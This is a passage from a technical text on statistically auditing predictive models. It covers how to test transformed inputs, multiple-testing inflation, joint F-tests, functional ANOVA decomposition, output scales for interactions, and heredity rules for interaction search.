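The third premise, validity, fails more often than you would expect from the arithmetic of a t-test, because the result also depends on how the model treats the other inputs. Suppose x1 and x2 are standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.8, and the outcome is x1². A developer fits a linear model with x1, x2 and x2², but not x1². The best coefficient for x2² is then 0.64, the square of the correlation, and with enough data the t-test will almost always find it significant. This happens because x2² substitutes for the missing x1², even though x2 carries no information about the outcome once x1 is known.

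A flexible model of the other inputs would avoid this error. But flexibility alone does not make a test valid, as the false alarms from Mandel and Barnett's permutation test showed.

### Searching for the best transform

Validity also fails when somebody tries many transforms and reports the best one. If x has no effect and a developer runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is

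1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401,

or about 40%. A simulation in *A significance test for the lasso* (2013) comes very close to this. It used 100 observations and ten mutually uncorrelated columns, none of which had any effect, and applied an ordinary test to whichever column fitted best. The false-positive rate was about 39%.

Ten transforms of one input are usually correlated, which lowers the figure, but developers can try far more than ten. Medical researchers often split patients into "high" and "low" groups at whichever value of a marker gives the smallest p-value. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, puts this method's false-positive rate at around 40% and estimates that a reported p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a real one of 0.05. In one published breast cancer study he checked, correction raised the p-values of two markers from 0.0224 and 0.0028 to 0.29 and 0.06.

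The method was still in use recently, and *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (Donnini, Bellan and colleagues, 2026) tested what it can produce. An earlier paper had linked a gene's activity to survival in brain cancer by splitting patients at an unspecified threshold. In one group of 104 patients, the best split gave a death rate 1.83 times as high in the high-activity group (p = 0.0041), but p rose to 0.094 after correction for the search for that split. Gene activity as a continuous measure was not significant, and a flexible curve fitted no better than a straight line, so there was no sign of a threshold. In another group of patients, the best split gave a lower death rate for high activity.

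Choosing the transform in advance avoids the extra false positives that come from trying several. In *Categorising continuous variables* (1991), Altman accepts three groups of equal size, for example, because they can be defined without looking at the outcomes. An auditor who cannot know in advance which transform will suit can choose it on one half of the data and test it on the other, or require a smaller p-value. With ten tests, a threshold of 0.005 for each keeps the overall false-positive rate below 5%. In an audit, however, the developer may already have tried ten transforms and kept only the column that worked. The auditor cannot see the nine that failed, so the safest course is to test the remaining column on data that the developer never had.

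### Columns that matter when the input does not

The last premise requires "significant" to mean the same thing for the column and for the input. In the running example, f = x1² + x2·x3 + 0.1·x4, a t-test on a column containing x1² tests a true slope of 1, while a t-test on x1 tests a slope of zero. A zero slope does not imply conditional independence, so this does not contradict decomposition. Horel and Giesecke use the average squared derivative, which does detect x1, as their simulation of a similar function showed.

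The two tests can also control for different inputs. A significant result when T(x) is tested alone does not show that x adds anything beyond the other inputs.

A more serious mismatch arises when the audit concerns the model's reliance on its columns. Suppose a network receives age as two columns, A for "under 40" and B for "40 or over", each containing 1 if it applies and 0 if not. The network's output contains the terms

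0.3·A + 0.3·B.

One of the columns is always 1 and the other 0, so the two terms add up to 0.3 for everybody. If an auditor masks A with a zero for a 30-year-old, the output falls by 0.3, and masking B does the same for a 50-year-old. Both columns appear to matter, yet changing anyone's age would not change the output. At 40, a person loses 0.3 from one column and gains 0.3 from the other. Masking hides this because it leaves both columns at 0, as if the person were neither under 40 nor 40 or over.

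The weights on columns made from one input can easily overstate that input's effect. Suppose a model has one column for people under 40 and another for everyone else. Adding the same amount to both weights and subtracting it from the model's constant leaves every prediction unchanged, so the individual weights are partly arbitrary. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.3, crossing the age of 40 changes the output by 0.2, which is less than either weight suggests. The reliable check is to change age in the original record, recompute every column made from it, and compare the outputs. Adding up the columns' attribution scores may also help, but it has its own difficulties.

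### Why a non-significant transform does not clear the input

Decomposition works in one direction only, so a transform of x1 can be insignificant even when x1 matters. In the running example, a t-test misses x1 because its slope is zero, and a better test does not always help. Suppose a developer replaces x1 with its sign, positive or negative. The sign gives no information about x1², the only part of x1 that matters here, so the outcome is independent of the sign given the other inputs. Even a perfect test with unlimited data would not find the sign significant.

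Some transforms lose no information. Income can be recovered from its logarithm, so each is a function of the other and decomposition applies in both directions. In a test of conditional independence, either both are significant or neither is. In a t-test, one can still be significant without the other, because the outcome may be linear in one but not the other.

Small samples are another reason for caution. Although Donnini and colleagues found no significant link between the gene and survival across their three groups of patients, their confidence interval ran from a 23% lower death rate to a 61% higher one for each standard deviation of gene activity. After correction, the p-value no longer provides evidence for an effect, but a moderate effect remains possible.

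### Testing all of an input's columns together

A joint test asks whether all the columns made from an input have coefficients of zero at the same time. In a linear model this is the F-test. The auditor fits the model once without the k columns made from x and once with them, and calculates

F = [(RSS0 − RSS1) / k] / [RSS1 / (n − p)],

where RSS0 and RSS1 are the sums of squared errors without and with these columns, n is the number of cases, and p is the number of coefficients in the larger model. If x has no effect, F will be around 1.

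The tutorial *Investigating and visualizing nonlinearity* uses two columns to represent x in a 200-case example, the logarithm of x + 1 and a second column that lets the fitted line bend. Together they reduce the sum of squared errors by 3,706.7, leaving 383.7.

| Null hypothesis | Columns tested | Reduction in squared error | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x has no effect | 2 | 3,706.7 | 951.6 | below 0.0001 |
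| The effect is a straight line in log(x + 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

For the first row, F is (3,706.7 / 2) / (383.7 / 197). An auditor who tested only the bending column would have found nothing, although x accounts for about 91% of the variation in the outcome.

A joint test can also be significant when no single column is. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, analyses the earnings of 445 people in a job-training experiment. The smallest p-value among ten background variables was 0.08, but the joint test gave F = 1.86 and p = 0.049. Those variables were separate inputs, and this pattern is more likely when several columns are made from one input, because the columns are so strongly correlated. For ages spread evenly between 20 and 60, age and its square have a correlation of 0.99, so their separate effects are hard to estimate.

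The same idea extends to smooth curves. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026) predict default from the daily history of a borrower's finances. The weight of each day follows a smooth curve with five coefficients, and they use a single test of whether the whole curve is zero. The fitting procedure penalises rough curves, which shrinks the coefficients and leaves the curve with fewer than five effective degrees of freedom. An ordinary test would therefore produce too many false positives, so they use one that accounts for the shrinkage. All three histories in their model had p-values below 0.001.

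Their results also show why reading coefficients one by one can mislead. The curve for available funds is positive three months before the prediction and strongly negative at the end. Together, the two parts mean that a borrower whose funds have fallen to a given level is riskier than one whose funds have risen to it. A reader who looked only at the early part would conclude that having more money raises the risk of default. The joint p-value shows that the history matters, but not which part of it does.

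*Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) proposes testing whether all the weights leaving an input column are zero in a network with one hidden layer. In its insurance example, age, body mass index, number of children, smoking and one column of the region code were significant. The test treats that region column as a separate input, so testing region as a whole would require a joint test of the weights leaving every region column. Nonzero weights do not guarantee that an input has an effect, because their contributions can cancel later in the network, as those of the two age columns did.

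Each unnecessary column in a joint test makes a real effect harder to detect, and the test can find only shapes that its columns can express. With x1 and x1³ as the columns, the running example would still show no effect of x1, because the curve is symmetric and neither column is. The test also has to include columns that combine the input with others. Frank Harrell's software package *Regression Modeling Strategies* includes these automatically. In a model where age and cholesterol interact, its overall test of age covers the interaction columns, and it reports the test for linearity separately.

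An auditor can call an input significant, given the other inputs, if one transform of it is significant, provided that the transform uses only that input, that nobody chose it by looking at the test data, and that the test is valid for conditional independence. Calling an input unimportant requires a joint test with columns flexible enough to fit any plausible shape, and enough data to rule out an effect large enough to matter. To find out whether a particular network uses the input, the auditor should change the input itself and recompute all the columns derived from it.

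## What counts as an interaction

Transforms of a single input cannot describe a network that uses two inputs together. In the running example, f = x1² + x2·x3 + 0.1·x4, no function of x2 alone captures the product x2·x3, however flexible it is. Statisticians call this an interaction and define it as a failure of additivity. Two inputs x1 and x2 do not interact in f if there are functions g and h such that

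f(x) = g(all inputs except x1) + h(all inputs except x2).

Two inputs x1 and x2 interact in a function f if f cannot be written as g + h, where g does not depend on x1 and h does not depend on x2. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, extend this definition to larger groups. A group of inputs interacts if f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of the group. In their example, x1·x2 + sin(x2 + x3 + x4), x1 interacts with x2, and x2, x3 and x4 have a three-way interaction. Three inputs can interact only if every pair of them does.

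To look for an interaction between two inputs, an auditor can change x1 from a to a′ and x2 from b to b′, keep everything else fixed, and calculate

D = f(a′, b′) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a, b).

D is the effect of changing x1 when x2 is b′, minus the effect of the same change when x2 is b. The inputs do not interact if D is zero for every choice of values. For two yes-or-no inputs, Ding shows that the coefficient of x1·x2 in a linear model equals this difference, calculated from the average outcomes of the four groups.

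The table gives D for five functions when both inputs rise from 1 to 2.

| Function | D | Interaction? |
|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 | Yes |
| log(x1·x2) | log 4 − log 2 − log 2 + log 1 = 0 | No |
| x1² | 4 − 4 − 1 + 1 = 0 | No |
| x1 + x2 | 4 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 0 | No |
| (x1 + x2)² | 16 − 9 − 9 + 4 = 2 | Yes |

Surprisingly, log(x1·x2) has no interaction even though it contains a product, because it equals log(x1) + log(x2), which is additive. x1² is non-linear, but raising x1 from 1 to 2 adds 3 whatever the value of x2. In x1 + x2, both inputs are important, but neither changes the effect of the other.

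People also confuse interaction, which is a property of the function, with correlation, which is a property of the data. Age and income tend to rise together, but a model that adds separate scores for age and income has no interaction between them. In the running example, x2 and x3 interact even though they are independent.

Neural networks create interactions in their hidden units. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a non-linear function to the total, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, a unit that applies this function to x1 + x2 − 1 computes a logical AND, outputting 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The interaction comes from the cutoff at zero, since the total itself is additive. Tsang and colleagues prove that inputs can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit, directly or through earlier units. In most networks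 all the inputs do, so the wiring alone rules out few interactions, and an auditor needs to know how large each interaction is.

### Splitting a function into main effects and interactions

The functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") measures this by writing f as a constant, a main effect for each input, an interaction for each pair, and so on up to all the inputs together:

f = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + …

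For independent inputs there is an explicit formula, which Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace back to 1948. Each component is the average of f given the inputs concerned, minus all the smaller components:

f0 = E[f]

fi = E[f | xi] − f0

fij = E[f | xi, xj] − fi − fj − f0

In the running example, whose inputs are independent, x1² averages 1/3 and the other two terms average zero, so f0 = 1/3. Given x1, the average of f is x1², so the main effect of x1 is x1² − 1/3. Given x2, x2·x3 averages zero because x3 does, so the main effect of x2 is zero, as is the main effect of x3. Given both x2 and x3, the average of f is 1/3 + x2·x3, so their interaction is x2·x3.

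| Component | Formula | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x1 | x1² − 1/3 | 4/45 | 43.7% |
| Main effects of x2 and x3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Main effect of x4 | 0.1·x4 | 1/300 | 1.6% |
| Interaction of x2 and x3 | x2·x3 | 1/9 | 54.6% |

The variances add up to the variance of f because the components are uncorrelated when the inputs are independent. Over half of the total comes from x2 and x3, which have no main effects, so an auditor who charted only main effects would conclude that these inputs do nothing. Pairwise components can miss effects in the same way. If f were x1·x2·x3, every main effect and every pairwise component would be zero, although every pair interacts under the definition of Tsang and colleagues.

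With independent inputs and baselines drawn from the data, an input's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of each interaction it belongs to. At x2 = 0.8 and x3 = 0.5 the interaction is 0.4, so each input received a score of 0.2.

### Why the split needs a convention

Without rules about averages, a developer can move effects between the components freely. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, demonstrate this with yes-or-no inputs. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. One developer could store it as an interaction table containing a single 1, with no main effects. Another could store it as

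x1 + x2 − (1 if at least one input is 1).

Both versions make the same predictions, but neither input appears to matter alone in the first. In the second, each input matters alone and the interaction reduces their combined effect.

Purification settles the matter by moving everything that a main effect could express out of the interaction. Suppose the four combinations of x1 and x2 are equally common, and start from the first version. When x1 = 1, the entries in the interaction table are 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. Subtract 0.5 from both and add it to the main effect of x1. The entries for x2 = 0 are now 0 and −0.5, and those for x2 = 1 are 0 and 0.5, so their averages of −0.25 and 0.25 move to the main effect of x2. This leaves

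| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| x1 = 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Every row and column now averages zero, so nothing is left to move. Finally, the average of each main effect goes into the constant. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes the procedure for more inputs, which starts with the largest groups of inputs and works down. For a function that is 1 when at least one input is 1 (a logical OR), the purified table has the same numbers as the one for AND, with the signs reversed. The two interactions therefore have the same pattern and strength but opposite signs, although Lengerich and colleagues call them identical.

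The result also depends on how common each combination is. Take the AND model again, with independent inputs that are each 1 with some probability:

| Probability that each input is 1 | Interaction's share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 5% |

D is 1 in all three cases because the function is the same. But when both inputs are usually 1, a 0 in either one normally changes the output, so main effects describe the function well. If two banks used the same model, an auditor could correctly report a strong interaction at one and a weak interaction at the other.

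Lengerich and colleagues found that purification makes a large difference in practice. They trained additive models with interactions to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending that US courts use in bail decisions. Before purification, many main effects learned by boosted trees had the opposite sign from those in other models. Purification made the effects much more consistent across models. In a model of California house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean before purification, but not after. Models that fit main effects before interactions are less affected, but purification can still change them. In one such model of deaths in intensive care, it hardly changed the curve for age but considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function.

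Purification can change the conclusions drawn from a benchmark. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined a simulation study that had seemed to show that random forests are bad at learning interactions. After purification, the interactions in the study's "interaction only" and "synergistic" settings were equally strong, but the main effects were three times as large in the synergistic setting. Interaction strength therefore could not explain differences in the forests' performance between the two settings.

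### Correlated inputs

The formula for independent inputs can report interactions that do not exist when the inputs are correlated. Suppose f = x1 + x2, where both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. Somebody with x1 = 1 has an x2 of 0.5 on average, so the average of f given x1 is 1.5·x1. By symmetry, the average given x2 is 1.5·x2. Subtracting both from f leaves

−0.5·(x1 + x2),

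which the formula labels an interaction, although the function is a plain sum. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, call this a redundant interaction, because it arises from information that the inputs share, and contrast it with a synergistic interaction such as a product. They show that Shapley values based on this split cannot distinguish the two. Under the definition of interaction as non-additivity, a redundant interaction is not an interaction at all, and an audit would be clearer if it did not use the word for it.

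The standard repair is hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its inputs. Under this rule, x1 + x2 correctly has no interaction. Ferrere and colleagues show how to build the components explicitly for continuous inputs if no combination of values within the inputs' ranges is impossible or vanishingly rare. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) states that the split is unique for categorical inputs if every combination can occur. Real records often violate these conditions. For example, nobody aged 20 has 30 years of work experience.

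Even a unique split can be misleading about the size of an interaction. For example, if the function is x2·x3 and the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the interaction accounts for all of the variance. If the inputs instead have a correlation of 0.5, hierarchical orthogonality gives a constant of 0.5, main effects of 0.4·(x2² − 1) and 0.4·(x3² − 1), and an interaction that accounts for 36% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.9, the interaction's share is about 1%. The function still multiplies its inputs, but the share falls because the square of either input closely approximates the product when x2 and x3 are nearly equal.

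The variances of the components also no longer sum to the total variance. With a correlation of 0.5, the two main effects have a variance of 0.32 each and the interaction has 0.45, which makes 1.09, while the total is 1.25. The missing 0.16 comes from the correlation between the two main effects, and there is no obvious way to assign it to either. Enouen and Liu describe the covariance of each component with f as the best available alternative, but this can be negative, which makes it an awkward measure of importance.

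An auditor studying the model itself has good reason to break the correlations between inputs deliberately. The auditor samples each input independently from its own column and applies the simple formula to the network's outputs. A product of inputs centred on zero then remains a pure interaction, and a sum remains purely additive. Enouen and Liu object that such methods overemphasise the algebra of the model, but this auditor wants to know the algebra. The main drawback, as with masking, is that the network's outputs for unrealistic combinations of inputs may be meaningless.

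### How the output scale creates and removes interactions

A network that predicts a yes-or-no outcome usually calculates the outcome's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then converts them to the probability p. An auditor can explain either number. Suppose the log-odds of default are −4 for an ordinary loan applicant, and each of two risk factors adds 2.

| Risk factors present | Log-odds | Probability of default |
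|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| One | −2 | 0.119 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |

On the log-odds scale, the factors do not interact, because each adds 2 whether or not the other is present. On the probability scale, D is 0.5 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018, or about 0.28. Adding one factor raises the probability by 10 percentage points, and then adding the other raises it by another 38.

Epidemiologists often use a third scale, comparing risks by dividing them, which amounts to using the logarithm of the probability. The first factor multiplies the risk by 6.6 and the second by only 4.2, so the interaction is negative on this scale, unlike on the other two. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (Plečko, 2024) therefore defines "no interaction" separately for differences in risk, log-risk and log-odds.

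D on the probability scale also depends on the starting point. If an ordinary applicant had log-odds of −2, the probabilities would be 0.119, 0.5 and 0.881, and D would be zero on both scales. Starting from log-odds of 0, D would be −0.28 on the probability scale. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) calls an interaction "mechanical" if it comes only from converting log-odds to probabilities, and "conceptual" if it is present before the conversion. The −0.28 is entirely mechanical because D is zero on the log-odds scale.

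A better conversion formula would not solve the problem. Brown, Zhang and Meng prove in *BELIEF in Dependence* (2023) that the two scales agree for every model about whether two yes-or-no inputs interact only if the conversion is a straight line. They also show that switching from one curved conversion to another can change whether the inputs interact. For example, a logistic model without interactions generally has some on the probit scale, which uses a slightly different S-shaped curve.

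### Removable interactions

Ding shows the effect of scale with 1,000 simulated cases in which y = exp(x1 + x2 + noise). In a linear model of y, the product x1·x2 had a coefficient of 7.38 and a t-statistic of 11.3, which is very strong evidence of an interaction. In a linear model of log(y), its coefficient was −0.018, with a p-value of 0.57. Both results are correct, because the average of y is proportional to exp(x1)·exp(x2), so x1 has a larger effect on y when x2 is high, while log(y) is the sum of x1, x2 and noise.

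Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. A removable interaction cannot reverse the direction of an effect, since an increasing transformation never turns a rise into a fall. The same product can therefore be removable over one range but not over another. If x2 and x3 are always positive, taking the logarithm of x2·x3 makes their effects additive. In the running example, the effect of x2 changes direction with the sign of x3, so no increasing transformation can remove the interaction.

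Effect reversals occur in real data. Berrington de González and Cox describe a large British study of hormone-replacement therapy and endometrial cancer. Among women with a body mass index below 25, those who had used one type of the therapy had 1.54 times the risk of those who had never used it. Among women with an index of 30 or more, users had 0.67 times the risk. The association reverses direction between the two groups whichever scale an analyst uses.

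Berrington de González and Cox point out that reversals like this one are relatively rare. They add that reporting only reversals, and dismissing all other interactions as artefacts of scale, would miss removable interactions of practical importance.

### Choosing a scale for an audit

The network's last layer adds up contributions in log-odds, so any interaction measured on this scale comes from the hidden units and not from the final conversion to a probability. An auditor who wants to know whether the network has learned to treat two inputs jointly should therefore use log-odds. However, few people can judge whether an increase of 2 in log-odds is large. It raises a probability of 0.119 to 0.5, but it raises 0.0001 only to about 0.0007, which would rarely affect a decision.

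The argument for probabilities is that decisions depend on them. If a bank lends 10,000 and recovers nothing after a default, its expected loss is 180 with neither risk factor, 1,190 with one and 5,000 with both. Adding the two separate increases to 180 would predict a loss of only 2,200 for an applicant with both. If the bank ignored the interaction because it was merely mechanical, it would charge that applicant far too little. In medicine, Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* that clinicians generally prefer differences in risk and understand them better than the alternatives. They also acknowledge that this measure mixes differences in patients' risk without treatment with real differences in how the treatment works.

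In a lung cancer study discussed by Berrington de González and Cox, the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. Compared with people exposed to neither hazard, people who only smoked had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed only to asbestos 10.2 times, and people exposed to both 43.1 times. If the effects multiplied, the last figure would be about 221, and if they added, it would be 30.9. The interaction is therefore strongly negative on the ratio scale and slightly positive, but not significant, on the additive scale. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. The additive scale is the right one for this question because the answer depends on how many cases the help would prevent. Berrington de González and Cox conclude that such a programme is unnecessary because the data fit an additive model, which seems too confident. The estimated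 extra risk from smoking was 32.9 for people exposed to asbestos and 20.7 for others, and the confidence interval for the combined risk ran from 20.1 to 88.6, so the data are also compatible with a much larger benefit for asbestos workers.

An audit needs to specify whether it averages before or after converting between scales, as well as which scale it uses. The functional ANOVA and Shapley values average over inputs, and the order can change the result. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal chance. The average log-odds are 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

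An audit that reports an interaction should therefore state the output scale, the scale on which it averaged, the population it averaged over, and whether it kept the correlations between inputs. When the results differ between scales, it should give both. For the two risk factors above, it could report that having both raises the probability of default by 28 percentage points more than the two separate increases combined, and that the network simply adds their effects on the log-odds scale.

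## Products, ratios and other features built from several inputs

Developers often combine inputs before a network receives them, for example by multiplying a debt by its interest rate, dividing debt by income, or replacing ten correlated columns with a principal component, which is a weighted sum that captures as much of the columns' variation as possible. Decomposition applies to these features as it does to transforms of one input, but only for the inputs as a group. A valid test that finds x1·x2 significant, given the other inputs Z, therefore shows that the outcome depends on the pair, but not that x1 matters, that x2 matters, or that the two interact.

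### A product that is significant because of one factor

Suppose the risk of default rises linearly with debt and does not depend on the interest rate. Debts are spread evenly between 0 and 40,000 and rates between 4% and 8%, independently of each other. A developer supplies only the yearly interest, which is debt times rate. This product has a correlation of 0.93 with debt, so it will be statistically significant with even a modest amount of data, although the interest rate is irrelevant. If the developer adds debt as a separate column, the product contributes nothing further.

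Principal components have the same problem, because their weights are calculated from how the inputs vary together, without using the outcome. For two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.6, the first component weights both equally. If the outcome equals x1, this component has a correlation of 0.89 with it, even though x2 has no effect.

Sometimes a combined feature is statistically significant when neither of its inputs is. In *Selective Mid-Wall Cardiac Dysfunction in Obesity* (2025), the ratio of muscle to fat predicted a measure of heart contraction in 31 people (p = 0.019). When the researchers entered the percentages of muscle and fat separately, the p-values were 0.159 and 0.757. They took this as evidence that the ratio is the better measure. The ratio did fit better, but a joint test of muscle and fat would have been a fairer comparison than two separate tests, and 31 people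 are too few to settle which form is right.

### Whether at least one input must matter

It seems obvious that if a pair of inputs matters, at least one of them must matter given the other. Statisticians call the underlying rule the intersection property:

if Y ⊥ x1 | x2, Z and Y ⊥ x2 | x1, Z, then Y ⊥ (x1, x2) | Z.

The rule holds if the inputs have a positive joint density, meaning every combination of their values can occur. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example of how it can fail without that condition. Let x1 lie between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and let x2 equal x1 plus an error of at most 0.3. The outcome is about 10 if x2 is positive and about 0 if it is negative. Both inputs always have the same sign, so neither improves a prediction that already uses the other, yet the pair predicts the outcome almost perfectly.

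Peters also proves that the rule does not need a positive density. For continuous densities, it is enough that the possible combinations of inputs form one region, or several regions linked by shared values of an input. The example has two regions, one with both inputs negative and one with both positive, and they share no value of either input. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, describes a corresponding condition for categorical inputs. The rule is guaranteed to hold unless some fact about a case can be determined from either input alone. For example, a borrower's postcode and telephone area code might each reveal the borrower's region. If default depends only on region, neither code will show an effect when tested given the other.

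The effects of near-duplicate inputs are hard to separate even when the rule holds. Two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.99 have a positive joint density, so if the pair matters, at least one of them must. But only 2% of each input's variance is independent of the other, so the auditor needs about 50 times as many cases to estimate its separate effect as precisely as with uncorrelated inputs. The auditor should then report that the pair matters and that the data don't show which input is responsible.

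Boege also discusses a second rule, composition, under which two inputs that are each independent of the outcome are also jointly independent of it. Exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds, breaks this rule, as the earlier example of two fair coins showed.

### Moving the zero point

Even when both inputs matter, a linear model can give contradictory answers about each one. Take the product in the running example, f = x1² + x2·x3 + 0.1·x4, and measure x2 from a and x3 from b, so that u2 = x2 − a and u3 = x3 − b. Then

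x2·x3 = (u2 + a)·(u3 + b) = u2·u3 + b·u2 + a·u3 + a·b.

The function is the same, but it now has terms for u2 and u3 alone. Their coefficients depend entirely on a and b:

| Zero points | Coefficient of u2 | Coefficient of u3 | Coefficient of u2·u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of both ranges (a = b = −1) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Middle of both ranges (a = b = 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle for x2, top for x3 (a = 0, b = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
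| Top of both ranges (a = b = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coefficient of u2 is the slope of x2 for cases where x3 equals b. In a model with a product of age and income, a t-test on income by itself therefore tests the effect of income at age zero, unless somebody has moved the zero point. Only the product's coefficient stays the same. Changing the units can change its size, but not its sign. (The main effects of the functional ANOVA don't have this problem, because they average over the other inputs.)

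Hao and Zhang (2015), in *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, propose a definition that does not depend on the zero points. An input is important if its own coefficient, the coefficient of its square, or the coefficient of any product containing it is non-zero. Under this definition, both x2 and x3 are important in every row of the table. An auditor can check whether an input is important by jointly testing all the columns that contain it.

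### Marginality and heredity

The statistician John Nelder's marginality principle requires a model with a product of two inputs to include both inputs as separate terms, whether or not these are statistically significant. In a 1994 passage that Hao and Zhang quote, he points out that leaving x1 and x2 out of a model that contains x1·x2 forces the fitted surface's saddle point to be exactly where both inputs are zero. There is usually no reason to expect it there.

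Heredity rules are stricter because they restrict which interactions a model may contain. Chipman (1994), in *Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors*, introduced the terms strong and weak heredity. Strong heredity allows an interaction only if both of its inputs have active main effects, while weak heredity requires only one. Chipman notes that shifting the inputs' zero points changes the family of models allowed by weak heredity but not the family allowed by strong heredity. For example, if a model contains C and C·D, where C = A + 1 and D = (B + 1)/3, multiplying out gives terms in A, B and A·B, which include a main effect of B even though the original model had no main effect of D.

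The heredity rules reduce the number of models to search. Three inputs and their three pairwise products give 64 possible models, of which weak heredity allows 45 and strong heredity allows 18. With ten inputs, strong heredity allows about one model in a thousand.

The difference between marginality and heredity matters when the true relationship is a pure product. Marginality then adds two unnecessary coefficients, as Hao and Zhang observe, but the model can still fit the product. A heredity rule excludes the product if no main effects are detected.

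### Are pure interactions rare?

Defenders of heredity argue that pure interactions are unlikely. Hao and Zhang point out that strong heredity fails only if a main effect is exactly zero, which is infinitely unlikely if coefficients can take any value. But a search can't find a main effect of 0.01 in 200 noisy cases either, so the argument is weaker in practice.

Chen, Li and Wang (2020), in *An Easy-to-Implement Hierarchical Standardization for Variable Selection Under Strong Heredity Constraint*, cite an analysis of 113 published experiments. An interaction between two inputs was significant 33% of the time if both main effects were, 4.5% of the time if one was, and 0.48% of the time if neither was. These rates favour looking first at inputs with main effects, but pairs without two main effects are much more numerous. Suppose 4 of 20 inputs have significant main effects. Then 6 pairs have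 two, 64 have one and 120 have none, and the same rates give about 2.0, 2.9 and 0.6 significant interactions. A search limited to pairs with two main effects (strong heredity) would miss almost two thirds of these interactions, while one that also included pairs with one main effect (weak heredity) would miss about a tenth.

Critics also object that the line between main effects and interactions is partly arbitrary. Morris, van Smeden and Pham (2023), in *The marginality principle revisited*, revive an example that Dennis Lindley put to Nelder in 1977. An experiment has two factors, each at level 0 or 1. The yield is 3 when the second factor is 0 and 5 when it is 1, and the first has no effect. Now keep the first factor and replace the second with a new one, which is 0 if the original two were at the same level and 1 if they differed:

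| | New factor = 0 | New factor = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First factor = 0 | 3 | 5 |
| First factor = 1 | 5 | 3 |

The recoded table is an exclusive-or. Every row and column averages 4, so there are no main effects, although the experiment and its yields have not changed. Nelder replied that such recodings may make no practical sense.

He was right about many experiments, but a developer's table can easily contain the awkward version. Suppose a payment is suspicious when the card's country differs from the shop's. If there are only two countries and they are equally common, neither the card's country nor the shop's predicts fraud alone. A developer who supplies a column for "countries differ" turns the interaction into a main effect, while supplying only the two countries leaves a pure interaction for the network to learn. The argument from invariance doesn't cover this case, because it concerns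 shifting and rescaling each input separately, while Lindley's recoding mixes two inputs.

Some pure interactions also have a natural zero point. Chipman mentions a relation from atmospheric science, Y = A·exp(B·C), whose logarithm, log(A) + B·C, has no separate term for B or C. Chipman therefore gives interactions without main effects a small prior probability instead of zero, so strong evidence can still get them into the model.

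### What happens when a search starts with main effects

With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, so many methods first select main effects and then consider only interactions among the selected inputs. The choice of zero point for each input doesn't affect what the first stage can find, because a linear fit without products gives the same slopes wherever the zeros are. Hao and Zhang prove that if the inputs are distributed symmetrically around their means, these slopes equal the main-effect coefficients measured from the means. Such a search therefore relies on the interacting inputs having non-zero main effects when measured from their means.

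*Penalized Interaction Estimation for Ultrahigh Dimensional Quadratic Regression* (Wang, Jiang and Zhu, 2019) gives an example of how misleading a written formula can be. The outcome is (1 + x1)·(1 + x2) plus noise, where x1 and x2 are independent and normal with mean −1. Multiplied out, this is 1 + x1 + x2 + x1·x2, which seems to obey strong heredity. But when the inputs are centered at their means, only the product of the centered inputs remains, so each input has zero covariance with the outcome.

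Wang and colleagues also ran simulations with 200 cases and 200 inputs, which give 20,100 possible squares and products. Three of these, x1·x6, x6·x10 and x6², had real effects on the outcome. They compared searches under the two heredity rules with their own method, which estimates interactions from how the outcome varies with products of centred inputs. They also tried a lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, on all the terms at once. The table gives the average share of the three real terms that each method found.

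| Inputs with main effects | Strong heredity | Weak heredity | Wang and colleagues' method | Lasso on all terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x6 and x10 | 88% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| x6 only | 35% | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| x1 and the unrelated x2 | 16% | 41% | 99% | 100% |
| None | 7% | 16% | 99% | 100% |

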